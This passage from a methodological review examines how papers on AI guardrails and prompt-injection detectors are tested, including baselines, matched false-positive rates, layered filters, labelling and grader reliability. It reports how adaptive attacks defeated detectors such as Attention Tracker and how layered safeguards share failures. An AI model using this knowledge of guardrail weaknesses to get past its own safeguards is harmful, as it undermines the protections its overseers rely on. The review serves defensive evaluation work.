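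Authors may respond to a gap by adding examples of the missing kind to the training data. This can improve detection of attacks and still make the detector worse overall. After Akhi added 24 examples, detection of encoded attacks with new structures rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the false positive rate on harmless prompts in the same encoded forms rose from 8.0% to 90.7%. The training data had no harmless examples in these forms, so the detector learned to treat the encoding itself as the sign of an attack. When a revised paper reports that a gap is closed, a reviewer should check that the new test includes harmless prompts of the same form.

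Even broad coverage of artificial attacks may not carry over to attacks that people write. Before the 24 examples were added, Akhi's detector caught only 22.2% of the 60 injections in a public, human-written collection.

### Attackers who respond to the guardrail

All the tests described so far use fixed attacks. Fomin points out that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar data, not how well it withstands someone trying to get past it. Liu treats the detection rates on the agent benchmarks as upper bounds, because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

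In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the guardrail or learns from its responses. Jia and colleagues ask the developers of every defence to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to it. Developers should use what they know about how their defence works to try to defeat it. Adaptive tests have overturned published results.

One of the defences Jia and colleagues examined, Attention Tracker, looks for signs of an injection in how an LLM distributes its attention over a text. Against an existing attack, it missed no attacks on one benchmark and 69% on another. Against an attack adapted to it, it missed 96% and 100%, respectively. Every attack that got past the detector also made the LLM carry out the attacker's task. The LLM was small, and the adaptive tests again used 50 and 25 cases, but the rise from 0% to 96% missed is far more than chance would explain.

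How hard the testers try affects the result. The first adapted version of the attack got past Attention Tracker in 66% of cases on the first benchmark, and a stronger version raised this to 96%. Adaptation can also fail. When Jia and colleagues adapted a simpler attack to SecAlign, the attack's success score fell slightly, from 0.06 to 0.04 on one benchmark and from 0.14 to 0.13 on the other. They suspect that the adapted text was too long for the model to handle well. A more powerful adapted attack scored 0.46 and 0.88. A paper that reported only the simpler attack could have said truthfully that SecAlign withstood an adaptive attack.

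There is no rule for how much effort is enough, so authors should describe theirs: what the attacker knew about the guardrail, what the attacker could observe after each attempt, how many attempts were allowed and how much computing power they used. The number of attempts matters a great deal, as the RAG experiment described earlier showed. Authors should also check that the adapted attack works against the unprotected system. Jia and colleagues' stronger attack did, scoring 1.00 on both benchmarks.

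The attacker in a test should know as much about the guardrail as the paper's safety claim assumes real attackers know. Anyone can download an open detector and practise against it in private, so its developers should assume that attackers will. If a filter runs only on a company's servers, a test in which the attacker sees only refusals may be realistic, but the paper should state that restriction.

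### The best attack and the average

Jia and colleagues stress that an attacker can use any available attack and needs only one to work. Suppose a paper tests ten attacks. Nine succeed 2% of the time and the tenth succeeds 80% of the time. The average ASR is 9.8%, but an attacker who finds the tenth attack will use it every time, so the paper should report the 80%.

Even the highest single rate can understate the danger if an attacker can try several attacks on the same target. If each of ten attacks works on 10% of targets, and the successes are independent, someone who tries all ten will succeed on about 65% of targets. If all ten work on the same targets, the figure stays at 10%. Readers can't tell from the ten separate rates how much the successes overlap. Authors can also report the share of targets on which at least one attack worked, which they can calculate from results they already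 have.

Some papers already report the worst case. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives each defence's highest ASR under fixed attacks and its highest under adaptive ones. The adaptive tests use only 40 cases. With so few, the highest of several rates is partly luck and tends to be a little too high, so authors who report it should repeat the most successful attack on new cases.

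If most of a company's attackers copy what they find online, an average weighted by how common each attack is would be the right figure for estimating how many attacks will get through in a typical month. It would not support a claim that the guardrail resists a determined attacker.

### No attack set is complete

Authors can fairly object that someone will always invent another attack. A reviewer who insisted on complete coverage could reject every paper on guardrails, however many attack sets it included.

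A paper can use an incomplete attack set if it limits its claim to the attacks and attacker effort it tested. Nobody can collect enough evidence to support "Our filter stops prompt injection", but a single test can support "At an FPR of 1%, our filter caught 82% of the injections planted in AgentDojo's tool outputs, and we did not test attackers who know about the filter". Goehausen and Sousa similarly list what their evaluation leaves out, including attacks in images and audio and attackers who adapt, and tell customers that the results apply only to the kinds of data tested.

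A paper that limits its claim still needs a strong test. A claim about a dozen templates that the authors wrote themselves may be accurate but useless to anyone choosing a filter.

A reviewer who asks for another test should name a kind of attack that the paper's claim covers and explain why the existing results don't show how well the guardrail handles it. The authors can then run the test or narrow the claim. For example, if they claim that their filter protects a multilingual help desk but test it only with English attacks, they could add attacks in the other languages or limit the claim to English.

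## Baselines, ablations and running costs

A guardrail can do well against a good attack set and still be no better than something simpler, cheaper or already available. The survey of RAG defences found that most papers make some comparison, so a reviewer usually has to judge the choice of baseline. Four baselines are worth looking for because each can rule out a different explanation for a good result.

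| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same model with no guardrail | The model would have refused the attacks anyway |
| A keyword list or small statistical classifier | The attacks are so easy to spot that any filter would catch them |
| A general-purpose LLM asked whether the request is harmful | The guardrail's special training or design adds nothing |
| The best existing guardrail for the same task | Users can already get better protection |

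Adding a guardrail does not always help. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Google's Gemini rose after the researchers added a Llama Guard filter. The best existing guardrail changes from month to month, so reviewers can fairly expect as a baseline only one that was available when the authors ran their experiments.

### When the simple filter wins

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) describe the AI access filter from the RAG survey that performed worse than a fixed filter. It uses an LLM to decide whether a user's role permits an answer. They tested it on 389 questions about Dungeons & Dragons spells, with character classes standing in for job roles. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball but not about a healing spell. The correct decision was to block 261 questions and allow 128. The baseline was a fixed filter that looks for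 the user's class among the labels on each document.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, the model ARBITER did best with. The top row, which the paper does not report, follows from the mix of questions.

| System | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every question | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ARBITER | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Static filter | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

An F1 of 0.89 is only 0.09 above the 0.80 that a program would score on this test by blocking everything. ARBITER let through about 23 of the forbidden questions and the static filter about five. Across all four models, ARBITER scored between 0.83 and 0.89 and the static filter 0.93 or 0.94.

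Lorenzo and colleagues report this and acknowledge that the gap could be a security weakness. They argue that ARBITER lets a company describe roles in plain language instead of labelling every document. But they gave the static filter a complete set of labels, which few companies have, and never changed the roles, so the experiment did not test the claimed advantage. A reviewer could ask them to remove or corrupt some of the labels and find the point at which ARBITER overtakes the static filter.

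### Small classifiers on unfamiliar data

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Four were simple baselines that they trained themselves: a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that looked only at which words a prompt contained, and classifiers based on three small language models, BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They trained these four on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others, with 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts.

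The table shows some of the results on the nine unfamiliar datasets. Zizzo and colleagues give precision instead of the false-positive rate (FPR), so the FPRs are calculated from their precision and accuracy figures.

| Defence | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 39.6% | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| ProtectAI (version 2) | 55.1% | 1.5% |
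| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Vicuna-13B's own refusals | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna-13B with a NeMo-style input check | 51.9% | 62% |

The GPT-2 classifier caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than either ProtectAI or Llama Guard 2. A paper that compared a new guardrail only with those two products could have reported an improvement without matching a small classifier that anyone can train. The random forest was much weaker. It had caught 61.8% of attacks on familiar datasets, so counting words did not carry over well to new ones.

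Vicuna, an old open model, refused nearly half of the attacks by itself. Adding the input check raised detection by six percentage points and caused most harmless prompts to be rejected.

Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations for the small classifiers' success. Public datasets may represent real attacks well enough, in which case cheap classifiers are a good choice. Alternatively, LLM-based guardrails may generalise better, but the public datasets are too narrow to show it. The results don't show which explanation is right. The unfamiliar prompts included well-known role-playing jailbreaks, so the classifiers may have been trained on the same kinds of attack even though the datasets were new to them.

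### General models against specialised guardrails

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported that general models that were asked only whether a prompt was harmful consistently did better than five specialised products. The title refers to the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. If general models did better everywhere, few papers on new filters would have much to offer.

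*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, found more mixed results. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised guardrails and general models, and reports each system's detection rate, FPR, delay per prompt and price. The content-moderation test covers plainly harmful requests and replies in 11 categories. The jailbreak test uses four collections of disguised requests, and the prompt-injection test uses two public collections. The table compares a leading system of each type.

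| Task | System | Detection rate | FPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
| | GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard (specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |

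On content moderation, the best systems of both types detect harmful content about equally well, and the specialised ones are typically about five times faster. Waibl and colleagues suggest that this task mostly involves a fixed list of harms, which a small classifier can learn.

Jailbreak detectors seem to respond more to the jailbreak template than to the request inside it. When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak templates, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised systems and 14.2% for general models. These rates depend on labelling such prompts as harmless. A company that wants to block anyone who uses a jailbreak template would count many of those flags as correct, and Lakera Guard would look much better.

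The general models did poorly on prompt injection, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. Waibl and colleagues asked them whether the prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injected instruction, and many injections contain no harmful request. PIGuard's lead may not extend to agents, since it did poorly on AgentDojo's tool outputs in Liu's test.

BELLS-O therefore narrows the earlier finding to jailbreaks. The two studies differ in several ways, so no single cause explains the change in results. The earlier tests date from January and February 2025 and covered few specialised products, while BELLS-O includes newer ones such as Qwen3Guard. The earlier study also ran jailbreak detectors on plainly worded harmful requests, which they were not built to catch, whereas BELLS-O tests each specialised system on its main task.

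*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* based half of its score on detection and half on false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts. It left out harmless prompts in jailbreak templates, on the grounds that the template makes them ambiguous. This probably helped the specialised products, since those are the prompts they most often flag by mistake.

A general model therefore belongs among the baselines whatever the task, because nobody can assume in advance which type will perform better. Including one is also cheap, since asking GPT-5.2 to judge 2,000 test prompts would cost roughly two dollars at the prices in BELLS-O.

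Authors should report the prompt they used for a general-model baseline. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four general models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time with the shortest prompt and 84.5% with either of the longer ones, while GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with the shortest and 86.1% with one of the longer ones. An author who tries only one wording may accidentally make the baseline look weak.

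A general model can also have an unfair advantage. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model came first with a detection rate of about 97%, but another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the small Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

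Suppose a paper compares two filters at the thresholds their developers chose. Filter A catches 92% of attacks and filter B catches 84%, so A appears to be better. But A's FPR is 6% and B's is 1%. The order reverses when both run at the same FPR:

| | Detection rate at 1% FPR | Detection rate at 6% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 70% | 92% |
| Filter B | 84% | 95% |

B is better at both settings. A ranked first only because its developers had set a more sensitive threshold. The ranking can also change with the false positive rate, as it did for PromptGuard and InjecGuard, so authors should compare filters at the same false positive rate, and it should be one that a real service could accept.

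A general model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but authors can still compare it fairly with their own filter by adjusting the filter's threshold until the two FPRs match. If neither system is adjustable, one is clearly better only if it has both a higher detection rate and a lower FPR. Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 don't meet that condition in the jailbreak test, and ranking them by detection rate alone would favor a product that flagged four in five harmless prompts.

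Guardrails with similar F1 scores can have very different false positive rates. On Zizzo and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets, the random forest had an F1 of 0.565 and Granite Guardian 0.560, but Granite Guardian caught more than twice as many attacks and raised over 200 times as many false alarms. The false positive rate may be in an appendix. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 in its main results and puts false positive rates in an appendix, where they range from about 2% to 38% depending on the training and test data.

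Authors know their own system well and have more reason to tune it than a competitor's. *StateFence* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents that do security work, handles this sensibly. It runs three public guardrails in the same test environment as its own defence. It tries them with a default setting and with a small set of thresholds and task instructions fixed in advance, then reports their best result.

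### An ablation of three layers

In an invented example, a guardrail has three layers: a keyword list, a small classifier and an LLM judge. It blocks a request if any layer flags it. The authors test every relevant combination of layers on 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests.

| Layers in use | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90 | 240 | 0.62 s |
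| Without the keyword list | 92 | 150 | 0.62 s |
| Without the classifier | 130 | 200 | 0.60 s |
| Without the LLM judge | 185 | 180 | 0.02 s |
| Keyword list alone | 600 | 120 | under 0.01 s |
| Classifier alone | 200 | 80 | 0.02 s |
| LLM judge alone | 150 | 100 | 0.60 s |

The keyword list catches 400 attacks by itself, but the other layers catch all but two of those. The list also blocks 90 harmless requests that the other layers would have allowed. The authors should probably remove it. They could then lower the classifier's threshold until the guardrail again blocks 240 harmless requests, and it would probably catch more attacks than before. Ablations, like other comparisons, should therefore be made at matched FPRs.

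The LLM judge causes nearly all of the delay and stops 95 attacks that the other layers miss. Readers can use the table to decide whether that is worth 0.6 seconds for a given service.

Papers sometimes add layers one at a time and credit each with the improvement that follows. In this example, the keyword list would get credit for 400 attacks if it were added first but only two if it were added last. Removing one layer at a time can also mislead. If two layers catch the same attacks, removing either one changes little, so both look useless even though the guardrail needs one of them. Reporting results for each layer alone and for the guardrail with each layer removed avoids both mistakes.

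The ARBITER paper reports a nearly complete ablation. With Qwen2.5-14B, F1 was 0.69 with the input filter alone, 0.87 with the output filter alone and 0.89 with both, so adding the input filter to the output filter raised F1 by only 0.02. Lorenzo and colleagues did not test the system without its fact-checker, so the fact-checker's contribution is unknown.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

In the invented example, the guardrail misses 90 of 1,000 attacks. The keyword list misses 60% of attacks, the classifier 20% and the judge 15%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.018, or only 18 missed attacks in 1,000. Multiplication is valid only if the layers' misses are independent, and an attack that gets past one layer is often hard for the others to catch.

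For two layers that examine the same prompts, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. The classifier and the judge miss 9.2% of attacks in common, while multiplying their miss rates gives 3%, so ρ is about 0.43. ρ can also be negative, in which case the layers have fewer misses in common than multiplying gives.

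*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the August 2026 study in which most single safeguards made little difference, also tested safeguards in combination. Its main target was Vicuna-7B, and the attacker optimised prompts for 100 harmful requests. Leaving out the one strong safeguard, a guard model, the other six gave these results:

| How the six-layer ASR was obtained | ASR |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
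| Counting requests on which all six failed when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled system | 57% |
| Best single layer, for comparison | 65% |

The 14% follows from the study's figures for each layer, though the study does not report it. A paper that relied on it would overstate the system's protection by a factor of about four.

The safeguards shared failures mostly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Controlling for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs of the six safeguards. A difference in mechanism is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards will fail on different attacks.

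Even the 47% estimate, which allows for overlap, was too low. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because the attack does not always succeed on the same requests when it is repeated. With no safeguard, it succeeded on about 74% of requests, and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Counting shared failures across separate runs can therefore indicate protection where there is none. The layers also affect one another, since some of them change the prompt or the model's instructions. The dependable way to measure their combined effect is to attack the assembled system.

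False alarms need the same treatment. The six layers together refused 82 of 100 harmless prompts, while the unprotected model refused eight. Counting every prompt that at least one layer refused when tested separately would have given 56. These prompts were harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but this is still a very large increase in false alarms for reducing the ASR from 74% to 57%. Vicuna-7B is an old model with weak safety training, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems, but the error in multiplying doesn't depend on the model.

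### Delay, memory and price

In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues propose judging a guardrail on security, efficiency and utility. They measure security by the ASR and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, and utility by the FPR. They measure efficiency by extra delay, which is the increase in average response time when the guardrail is added, and memory overhead, which is the increase in peak GPU memory use.

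In one comparison of guardrails, GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, had the lowest average attack success rate but also the highest memory use and one of the longest delays. Most of the others added no more than about half a second. SelfDefend added almost no delay because it checks the request while the main model is already working on it. However, one version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look toxic.

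Wang and colleagues also combine their five measures into one score by rescaling each from 0 to 1 and taking the average. Prompt Guard comes first, although it lets through 59.7% of the attacks, and GuardReasoner as an input filter comes last. Delay and memory make up two-fifths of the score, which rewards guardrails for being small. Having no guardrail would score about 0.68 on the same scale, ahead of seven of the 13 configurations they tested. Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the setting. Waibl and colleagues keep their four measures separate for this reason, and a reviewer should ask for the separate figures whenever a paper ranks systems by a combined score.

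Cost and delay also depend heavily on the test setup. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 harmful-request prompts when it processed them one at a time, and less than half a cent when it processed them in batches. PIGuard's delay averaged 0.21 seconds, but it was about 0.03 seconds on five of the datasets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long prompts. Waibl and colleagues' timings include network delay for commercial services but not for models run on their own hardware. A delay figure means little unless the paper gives the hardware, the length of the prompts and the number processed at once.

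An average can also hide a slow minority of requests. The Generative Application Firewall's measure, the time within which 95% of replies begin, is less likely to hide them. Authors can easily report both this figure and the average.

Some defences need extra calls to the main model. Zizzo and colleagues note that SmoothLLM, which tests several altered copies of each prompt, can need up to ten. In their comparison, memory use ranged from 91 megabytes, for a detector that matches prompts against known jailbreaks, to 26 gigabytes, for Vicuna-13B.

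Short delays add up when an agent makes many tool calls. If a guardrail takes 1.25 seconds to check each call, as GPT-5.2 did for each prompt in BELLS-O, 100 sequential calls will take about two minutes longer. At PIGuard's average speed, the checks would add 21 seconds. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate delay, but ARBITER sends every permitted question through an input filter, retrieval, an answering model, a fact-checker and an output filter. The static filter that outperformed it only compares labels before the model answers.

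## Labels, judges and sample sizes

Every rate in a guardrail paper depends on who decided which items were harmful. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers relabelled posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated. They used Bluesky's own list of harms, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. The researchers judged 83.7% of the posts unsafe. A filter that flagged exactly those posts would detect 100% of the harmful posts by the researchers' labels, but 83.7% if every post Bluesky moderated counted as harmful.

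Labelling errors matter most when a paper claims a very low false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose a test contains 1,000 items labelled harmless, and 10 of them are actually harmful. A perfect filter would flag those 10, so its measured FPR would be 1%. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the test can't support a claimed FPR of 0.1%, however many items it contains, unless someone rechecks the labels.

### Labels and written policies

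Moderation researchers usually score a system by how often it agrees with past human decisions. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work for Reddit, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that this method treats every disagreement as the system's mistake. But sometimes the moderator applied an unwritten custom, and sometimes the rules allow either decision.

In one study, a second LLM checked whether each decision by an AI moderation model followed from the written rules. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the moderation model's F1 against human decisions was 45.7%, but the second LLM rated 92.3% of its decisions defensible. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the gap, because F1 gives no credit for harmless posts that the model correctly approved, while the 92.3% includes them. Another sample, with more contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. In that sample, the model agreed with the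 human label on 66% of 19,899 posts, and the second LLM rated 87.3% of its decisions defensible.

The second LLM may also have been too lenient, since it accepted any decision that the rules could reasonably support. When O'Herlihy and Català gave it more detailed versions of the same rules for 37,286 decisions, the share of cases in which it would also have accepted the opposite decision fell by 10.8 percentage points. Because its verdicts depended on the wording of the rules, a reviewer should ask for the exact version of the written policy that the labellers used.

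Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, a guardrail benchmark, so that each label was tied from the start to a policy rule that readers can look up. Their software collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including social media, finance, law and education, and GPT-4o helped extract over 1,000 rules from them. LLMs with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule, and a further prompt produced harmless counterparts on the same topic.

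Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, which performed very unevenly. Llama Guard 4 caught 54.8% of violations of messaging platforms' rules but 3.8% of violations of rules based on the EU's AI Act. Kang and colleagues treat such differences as gaps in coverage. But Llama Guard 4's categories follow a general list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, not the AI Act. Its low score on the Act may mean only that Meta built it to enforce a different policy, though the score still matters to a company that has to comply with the Act.

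Labels made this way are correct only if the LLM broke or followed the rule as instructed. A reviewer should look for evidence that people checked a sample of the items against the rules. Most of the policies in *POLY-GUARD* come from Western institutions and global platforms, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) recommend almost the opposite in the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They want jailbreak datasets to contain only content that most or all developers consider harmful, because no definition of harm is valid everywhere. This is better for comparing products fairly, but for a claim that a guardrail protects a bank or a school, the labels should follow that institution's policy.

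### When annotators disagree

People often disagree even with a written definition. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people labelled the intent behind 392 conversations. They disagreed on 30.1% of conversations for non-violent crime, but on only 2.3% for hate speech. Three LLMs disagreed on 8.4% and 1.35%, respectively. Some of the human disagreement was error, because annotators who were supposed to judge each category separately sometimes filed a conversation under a related one, such as financial harm, and didn't judge the others.

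*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of LLM annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Even when annotators agree, they can be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four automated judges were almost unanimous about replies to some harmful requests but contradicted the human labels.

Labels also depend on who assigns them. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that crowd workers' demographics affected how they labelled posts about US elections. Replacing these workers with LLMs may not add further bias. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent or substantial bias in LLM labels towards any demographic group, and disagreement among people best predicted disagreement between an LLM and a person.

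Contested items should have their own label. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese questions and replies, uses three labels: safe, unsafe and disputed. Several models proposed the labels, and three experts checked samples without seeing the proposals. The policy behind the labels is private, so outsiders can recalculate the scores but cannot check the labels against it.

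### Authors who correct the labels

When a guardrail's output differs from a benchmark label, the label may be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a review of 1,420 of its filter's failures against the developers' own written policy, which concluded that most of the apparent misses were labelling errors. The paper reports scores with and without the corrections, which is good practice, and calls the corrected scores a conservative lower bound because the developers did not review every failure. But a review of failures alone can never lower a score, because cases where the filter's output matched a wrong label still count as successes.

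Correcting labels only where a filter appears to fail inflates its score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test items are mislabelled, and the filter is right on 810 of the 900 correctly labelled items and 50 of the mislabelled ones. Its true accuracy is 86%. Its accuracy against the benchmark is also 86%, because it agrees with the other 50 wrong labels. If the developers then review only its 140 apparent failures, they find the 50 cases in which the filter was right and raise the score to 91%. They should instead have people relabel a random sample of all the items without seeing the filter's verdicts.

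In *Protect* (2025), a "teacher" model relabeled the guardrail's data and changed about 21% of the original labels. If a guardrail is trained and tested on labels from the same teacher, its score partly measures how well it imitates that teacher.

### Error rates by dialect, group and language

Toxicity classifiers made more mistakes on some people's writing long before LLM guardrails existed. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) cite studies from 2017 and 2019 in which moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. The training data were often poor. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Moderation* that a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist tweets in one hate-speech dataset. Classifiers also learned to treat neutral mentions of women as a sign of abuse, because abusive text often mentions the people it targets.

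Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that such problems remained. A Google service flagged 385 of 400 computer-generated statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless. Its FPR on these statements was therefore at least 92.5%, compared with 39.1% across the whole dataset. The table gives each service's FPR on two collections of human-written comments.

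| Service | FPR on Civil Comments | FPR on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 42.3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% |

Some of the difference between the columns may come from the labels. For Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues used only comments that every annotator agreed on, which leaves out the hardest cases. The HateXplain posts are also shorter, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

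The dialect problem persists in 2026, at least in filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim and colleagues had an LLM rewrite image requests in five English dialects and ran the original and rewritten versions through the same filters. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. That rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught slightly fewer harmful requests in African American and Jamaican English.

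Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The filters still responded differently to dialect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the difference. Retraining one filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed most of the problem. The dialect text was machine-written, so a test on requests from people who speak these dialects would be stronger evidence.

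English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which concerns models' own refusals, found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to attack in English than in languages with little training data. Some extreme results came from bad translations. Automatic translation checks can also fail. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0*, an LLM rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate.

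If a paper claims to protect a mixed population, it should report the FPR and detection rate for each large group of users.

### How the judge's set-up changes the score

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the choice of judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, using five benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer. Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged every reply. The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

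| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 for breaking a policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A paper could therefore report that either 97% or 12% of the same replies were unsafe, depending on the scorer. With the scorer that counts almost any answer as unsafe, a guardrail would also get credit for blocking replies that the other scorers label harmless.

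Across all the tests, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. They changed the judge model, instructions and threshold together, so the experiment does not show which of these matters most.

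The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under most set-ups. The models in between moved more, and one tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. Benchmarks gave mostly similar safety rankings for fraud (a mean correlation of 0.84), but not for privacy (0.29). The study tested chat models without guardrails, but papers on guardrails use the same kinds of scorer. ASRs from two papers are comparable only if the judges had the same set-up.

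### Graders that call compliance evasion

A judge can agree with a better judge on most replies and still miss every successful attack, as Bin Safi (2026) found in *The Missing Compliance Class*. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine styles of attack and sent the resulting 900 prompts to two models. Eight graders, given the same instructions, then labelled the replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share of replies each grader labelled as compliance.

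| Grader | Replies from Qwen2.5-7B | Replies from Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the Gemma replies, yet it labelled none of them as compliant. The agreement rate is weak evidence that Llama grades well, because Gemini labelled 71.6% of the replies as refusals, and a program that called every reply a refusal would have done almost as well.

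The small graders mostly labelled compliant replies as evasive. Their instructions described evasion partly as deflecting into fiction or educational overviews, and several of the attacks are requests for harmful information in those forms. Bin Safi suggests the small graders labelled replies by their form instead of their content, but did not test this by changing the instructions.

Human labels support the larger graders' results. People judged about 27% of the Qwen replies and 28% of the Gemma replies compliant, though these estimates come from small samples. Without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate was still two to three times the lowest.

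In a guardrail paper, such a grader would make the ASR look close to zero. Reporting the ASR without the guardrail would help expose the problem, because it would also be close to zero. Bin Safi recommends the even simpler check of printing how many replies received each label. If the table shows 180 evasions and no compliance, someone should read the evasions.

Judges can also err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of the four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But a fifth judge had already flagged every reply in the study as harmful, so most of the easy refusals were missing. The result applies to the replies that attackers would report as successes, and it probably understates how well the judges do overall.

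False successes build up when an attacker tries many times and stops at the first reply that the judge flags as harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is about 63%, even if the model never gives a harmful reply. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. It appeared to be the strongest attack on one model but was the weakest after correction for the judge's errors.

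### Checking a judge against people

A paper should give the judge model's exact version, its settings, its full instructions with any policy text and examples, and the score at which a reply counts as unsafe. If the judge rates each reply several times, the paper should explain how it combines the ratings. Bin Safi's reference grader gave inconsistent labels on 12.1% of the Qwen replies over three attempts. The overall compliance rate moved by only 0.4 points between attempts, so this noise matters mainly for small subsets, such as the replies to one kind of attack.

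The authors also need to compare the judge with people on the replies from their own experiment:

1. Draw random samples of the replies that the judge called successful attacks and of those it called failures, both with and without the guardrail.
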